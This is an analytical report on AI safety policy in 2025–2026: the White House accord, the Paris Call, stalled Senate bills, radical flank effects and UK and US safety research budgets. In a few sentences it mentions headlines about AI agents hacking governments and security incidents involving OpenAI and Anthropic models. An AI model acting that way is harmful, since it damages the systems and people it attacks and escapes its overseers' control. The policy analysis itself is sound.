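On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a committee of each board review the results. The Associated Press quoted Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and noted that companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

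The accord applies to identifiable parties, but it has no penalty and no regulator with power to enforce it. According to its text, codifying the steps "may make sense" over time. To make them binding, Congress would have to turn them into duties, specify what the auditors must check, and attach a penalty for refusing. Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI's development.

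Many of the scientists have asked for independent checks, but the companies' promise of external audits may not be due to them. Twelve weeks before the promise, Illinois passed a law that will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. The companies may simply have promised to do sooner, and everywhere, what one state was going to require.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The list of signers is uncertain. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Both include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and neither includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

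The signers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have the means to shut down their models, including during training. This overlaps with the employees' request for tools to pace development, because a company that cannot stop a training run cannot slow down when asked to. But the employees wanted tools that would let countries verify one another's restraint, which a company's ability to shut down its own models does not provide.

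The developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and will presumably decide for themselves when that applies. Governments agreed to explore whether a mechanism for sharing warnings would help. They set no deadlines, common limits on risk or penalties. The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards applies to standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so it adds little in a country that has none. To make the call binding, each state would have to write its promises into domestic law or join an enforceable treaty.

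The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists earlier work that prepared for it, including the September Security Council meeting and the Norwegian and Finnish call, but no statement by scientists. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, supports the Paris Call. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped to launch the earlier red-lines call, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. The Center is therefore not treating it as the agreement that the red-lines campaign asked for, and an evaluator should not either.

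### Bills in Congress

A federal bill does not become law until both houses pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. None of the AI safety bills of autumn 2026 had become law. By mid-September, senators had at least three proposals, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for voting on any of them, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

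Two senators tried to advance AI bills by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a single objection stops a bill, and both failed. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports the failed attempt by Kennedy, a Republican, to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Neither failure shows how a majority of the Senate would have voted, so an evaluator should not record either bill as voted down.

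The other efforts had more support but were no more successful. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their joint bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Other negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

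That draft is the closest Congress has come to creating a power to stop a release. It also shows why counting laws can mislead. If Congress overrode the state laws but gave the federal regulator little money, the country would have a new AI safety law and possibly weaker rules. A House draft from June would have suspended state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

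Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A researcher could compare the new versions with the old ones to see which provisions members added after the autumn's warnings.

### Do extreme demands help moderate rules?

Supporters of a ban can object that preference attainment is an unfair measure of their influence. Perhaps nobody expected governments to prohibit superintelligence within a year, and the demand was useful because it made audits and incident reports look mild. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, which can also be negative if opponents use the extreme demand to discredit everyone who wants regulation.

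California offers some support for the positive version, with SB 1047 as the extreme proposal. The committee's staff described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", and Anthropic explained its support partly by contrasting the two bills. Without SB 1047, companies might have attacked SB 53 as the radical option. But the same history is also consistent with the possibility that Wiener could have passed a narrow bill in 2024 and lost a year by asking for too much.

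The timing provides weaker evidence that the later statements influenced legislation. Campaigners launched the red-lines call after California's legislature had passed SB 53, and the superintelligence statement appeared three weeks after Newsom signed the bill. In New York, Hochul obtained a weaker act two months after the superintelligence statement. Illinois adopted a stronger law the following summer, but incidents and company support explain that at least as well as the statements do.

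Experiments on other movements aren't very encouraging either. The social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported in 2022 that radical tactics, such as damaging property, increased support for a movement's moderate faction, but a radical agenda did not. The people who signed the superintelligence statement made a radical demand using about the most moderate tactic there is. However, these experiments measured ordinary Americans' opinions of climate and animal rights groups, and a company deciding which law to oppose may reason differently.

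Records from the people who accepted the moderate rules would be better evidence. Company staff might have recommended supporting audits in an internal memo because a ban was gaining support, or a senator's staff might have recorded that members agreed to incident reports as an alternative to Sanders's bill. Researchers could also ask state legislators to rate an audit law, after having a random half of them read a proposed ban. Those who read the ban should rate the audit law more favourably than the others if the ban increases support for it, and less favourably if the ban backfires.

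Earlier versions of the Senate draft could help show, without an experiment, whether Sanders's ban influenced it. Sanders announced the ban on 3 September, and news of the negotiators' plan to let Washington block unsafe models came eleven days later. A radical flank effect would produce that order, but the summer's break-in could also have led to the plan. If an August draft already included the power to block models, Sanders's ban cannot have been its source. If the power first appeared after 3 September, and a negotiator who opposed the ban recalls offering that power as a compromise, the ban probably helped.

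## Research funding

Governments can fund AI safety research without passing new rules, so scientists might influence a budget even where legislators ignore them. Funding is a useful indicator because a minister who gives £60 million to an AI institute can't also give it to hospitals, whereas quoting a scientist costs nothing. Budgets also have dates and amounts, and officials usually publish a reason for an increase. The signers of the 2023 pause letter asked for public money for technical safety research, so an increase in that funding would match at least one of their requests.

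### How budget figures mislead

Governments do not always spend what they announce. The National Audit Office (2025) found that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25. DSIT funds the UK AI Security Institute, but the shortfall covers all the department's work and may be unrelated to AI. An evaluator looking for the institute's 2025–26 spending would start with the accounts DSIT (2026) published in July.

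Money spent late can also look like new funding. The US standards agency, NIST, received $51.0 million from Congress for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million of it to contracts, salaries and other costs. In 2026 it received $56.0 million and expected to commit $70.0 million, presumably because it had carried money over. An evaluator who looked only at commitments would see an expected rise of 83% soon after the superintelligence statement of October 2025, although funding from Congress rose by only 10%.

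Relabelling is harder to detect. If a ministry starts calling an existing cybersecurity programme "AI security", its safety spending appears to grow even though the work hasn't changed. Evaluators can also count the same money twice. For example, Canada's safety institute contributes to a British research fund, so adding the two budgets would overstate the total.

Even a real increase in safety funding may not mean that safety has become a higher priority. Suppose a government spends £10 million of its £100 million AI budget on safety, and three years later spends £20 million of £300 million. Safety spending has doubled, but its share of the budget has fallen from 10% to under 7%.

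### Which came first

The table lists the main public decisions on AI safety funding since 2024. The events in the third column came before the decisions but did not necessarily cause them.

| Date | Decision | What came before it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Canada promises C$50m over five years for a safety institute | Bletchley summit | Safe development and use of AI |
| March 2025 | UK offers £5m for research on AI security | First full safety report, Paris summit | Public confidence and wider use of AI |
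| 2025 | EU invites bids for about €9m of technical work on AI safety | AI Act | Enforcing the Act |
| June 2025 | UK gives its institute £240m over four years | The government's turn towards growth | Maintaining current operations |
| July 2025 | UK launches the £15m Alignment Project | The same | Protection from AI's most serious risks |
| January 2026 | US Congress gives its AI centre up to $10m | Superintelligence statement | Expanding existing AI work |
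| By June 2026 | White House requests $27m for the centre | Trump's AI Action Plan | American dominance in AI |
| October 2026 | UK promises its institute another £120m | Hugging Face break-in, employees' letter, a new Chancellor | Understanding AI's capabilities and risks |

Canada's decision came five months after a summit, and the EU's followed from a law that the Commission has to enforce. The EU figure covers a single tender. The EU AI Office also promotes the use of AI, so its whole budget would overstate what it spends on safety. Counting EU research calls on "trustworthy AI" could also overstate safety spending, because they can fund work that makes ordinary products more reliable as well as research on controlling advanced systems.

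### Britain's institute

The £240 million of June 2025 was a small cut. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which is 9% less per year even before inflation. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out more than four months before the decision, so it did not produce a visible rise, but it may have prevented a deeper cut. Treasury papers listing the options ministers considered would help to show whether it did.

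The institute's origins are a better test of the 2023 statements. It began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The British government announced the taskforce in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. The government gave it £100 million in April. Ministers first described its job largely as helping Britain to build and adopt such models, but by the summer, after both 2023 statements, it worked mainly on safety research. If the statements influenced British spending, they probably did so in those few months, by changing what the money was for rather than how much there was. Minutes of the discussions about the taskforce's purpose would be better evidence of this than any later budget.

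The clearest increase came in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million to keep Britain "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks". Several explanations fit the timing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe an autumn of headlines about agents hacking governments, terrorists trying to weaponise language models, and calls for pauses in AI development. John Healey had also replaced Rachel Reeves as Chancellor since the 2025 decision.

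The package fits the incidents better than the statements. The Treasury paid for more testing of models and better cyber defences, which are natural responses to a break-in. "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools that would let countries slow AI development together, which do not appear among the security measures. It would help to know when the institute asked for the money. If it requested £120 million before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither the break-in nor the letter prompted the request, though either could have persuaded the Treasury to grant it.

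### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* described it as a £15 million fund. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Ministers released that announcement as the India AI summit closed. They also announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and promised a second round for the summer.

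That round does not seem to have happened. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An evaluator who recorded the February promise as funding would have counted money that researchers never received. The first round is one of the few cases where the public figures cover awards as well as announcements.

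The second edition of the safety report came out less than three weeks before the February announcement, but the fund and its partners were already in place, and the summit is enough to explain the date. Yoshua Bengio had a more direct way to influence the project than his report, since he sits on its advisory board, as the UK government announced at the launch. If his advice changed which projects received grants, he had influence over public research. The growth of the fund cannot show whether this happened, but the board's comments on individual applications could.

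### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has a much smaller budget. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress allocated it "up to $10,000,000" for 2026, which is a ceiling with no guaranteed minimum. Congress had set the same ceiling for 2024, before the two full editions of the safety report and the superintelligence statement were published. None of the three led Congress to raise it.

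The White House then asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million in 2027. Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the new total as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*. NIST justifies the increase by citing Trump's AI Action Plan and America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The money would pay for tests of cybersecurity and biological threats, which many of the scientists also want, and for evaluations of Chinese models. The request came after the change of government and the Action Plan of July 2025, but before the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter.

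Congress was also considering more money by then. On 25 June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would permit this spending but not provide the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

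These figures make a good baseline because Congress and the White House proposed them only weeks before the July break-in and letter. There has been no sign of an increase since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the centre's allocation in November at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's spending bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for the centre. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Congress is still negotiating, and the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December.

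More money might not lead to more public knowledge about AI risks. NIST proposed to measure the centre's success by the number of test reports it published, with eight in 2027 if Congress granted the increase and four if it did not. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing them by August 2026. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, so a larger budget could result as much from a company's lobbying as from scientists' warnings.

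### The safety report and the UN Panel

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN Panel do not seem to have published separate budgets that could be compared over time. Britain's AI Security Institute houses the report's secretariat, so the institute's budget probably includes the cost. Since Britain commissioned the report, this spending is weak evidence of the report's influence. It would be stronger evidence if a government that had not commissioned the report began paying for it after reading an edition.

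UN staff support the Panel, and governments can make voluntary contributions. If the UN reassigns existing staff to this work, the Panel's resources grow without any government paying more. A public, dated list of contributions would show governments' support better than the 117 votes for the Panel's members, because governments can vote without spending money. The most informative entry would be a first contribution from a government that had shown little interest before the Panel's preliminary report.

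### Company and philanthropic money

Evaluators should count private funding separately, partly because the same donors often support both the research and the statements. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction-risk statement. It is also the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which compared the British fund with about $12 million from Open Philanthropy. If such a donor gives more to research after a statement, the statement may have had no effect on the donor, who already cared enough to fund both.

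The Alignment Project mixes public and private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, an amount equal to nearly half of the fund's growth since its launch. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies also fund it. Unless the partners publish their individual contributions, nobody can tell from the total whether the British government's contribution rose.

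The new British biosecurity programme has the same problem on a larger scale. The government promised £165 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits. Counting the credits at face value could more than double the programme's apparent size, but they presumably cost the companies less than that. The companies also have reasons to be generous. The AI Security Institute tests their models but has no legal power to demand access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so both sides benefit from good relations.

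### Safety's share of British AI spending

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that in June 2025 the British government set aside £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, including the institute's £240 million. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30, the same four years as the institute's money, so the institute's share was roughly 12%.

The October 2026 package was worth about £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), with £120 million for the institute. If the new money covers the same four years, the institute will receive £360 million out of £2.6 billion, or 13.8%. Its budget grew by 50%, but its share grew by less than two percentage points because the rest of the AI budget grew too.

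| How one counts (planned spending, 2026–27 to 2029–30) | Before the October package | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute as a share of the Action Plan and the package | £240m of £2.0bn (12.0%) | £360m of £2.6bn (13.8%) |
| The same, with the main research funder's AI money added to the total | £240m of £3.6bn (6.7%) | £360m of £4.2bn (8.6%) |
| The first row, with the new biosecurity and cyber programmes counted as safety | £240m of £2.0bn (12.0%) | £655m of £2.6bn (25.2%) |

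The second row includes the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed to AI over the same period. The UK government says this sum includes work done on DSIT's behalf, so some of it may already be in the £2 billion. The overlap affects the size of the share, but it rises by about two points on either count.

Counting biosecurity and cyber defence as safety makes far more difference. It doubles the share, partly because the "before" figure leaves out what Britain was already spending on them. A laboratory that uses AI to detect dangerous pathogens may well be a good investment, but it does not study how to keep advanced AI under human control. Anyone making the comparison should decide what counts as safety before looking at the numbers.

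The modest rise in the first row also depends on there being no other new AI money. If the Budget of 28 October brought total new AI spending to £1 billion instead of £600 million, the institute's share would still be 12%, so this measure would show no change in priority.

The American figures allow only a narrower comparison, within NIST. If Congress approved the agency's request, the centre's share of NIST's AI funding would rise from 19% to 37%. Its share of NIST's whole budget, excluding local projects chosen by members of Congress, would rise from 0.9% to 3.2%. Part of the second increase would come from cuts to the rest of the agency. If NIST's budget stayed the same, the share would rise only to 2.3%. Neither figure is a share of the US government's total AI spending, which is far larger. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes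 a pledge about 185 times the centre's requested budget. Without a comparable total for an earlier year, nobody can say whether safety's share of federal AI money is rising or falling.

### Records that would allow attribution

Published budgets give the amount and the official reason, but the useful evidence is in the requests that came before them. In Britain, that evidence is the department's bids to the Treasury and the Treasury's replies. In the United States, it is NIST's submissions to the Commerce Department and the Commerce Department's submissions to the White House budget office. If the amount requested was the same before and after a statement, the statement probably did not affect it.

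American agencies prepare their budgets more than a year ahead, so the request for 2028 is the first that NIST officials could have drafted in response to the employees' letter. The letter, the break-in and OpenAI's lobbying would each explain a larger sum for testing models about equally well. A new budget line for verifying how fast companies in other countries train their models would be better evidence that the letter had an effect, especially if earlier drafts did not contain one.
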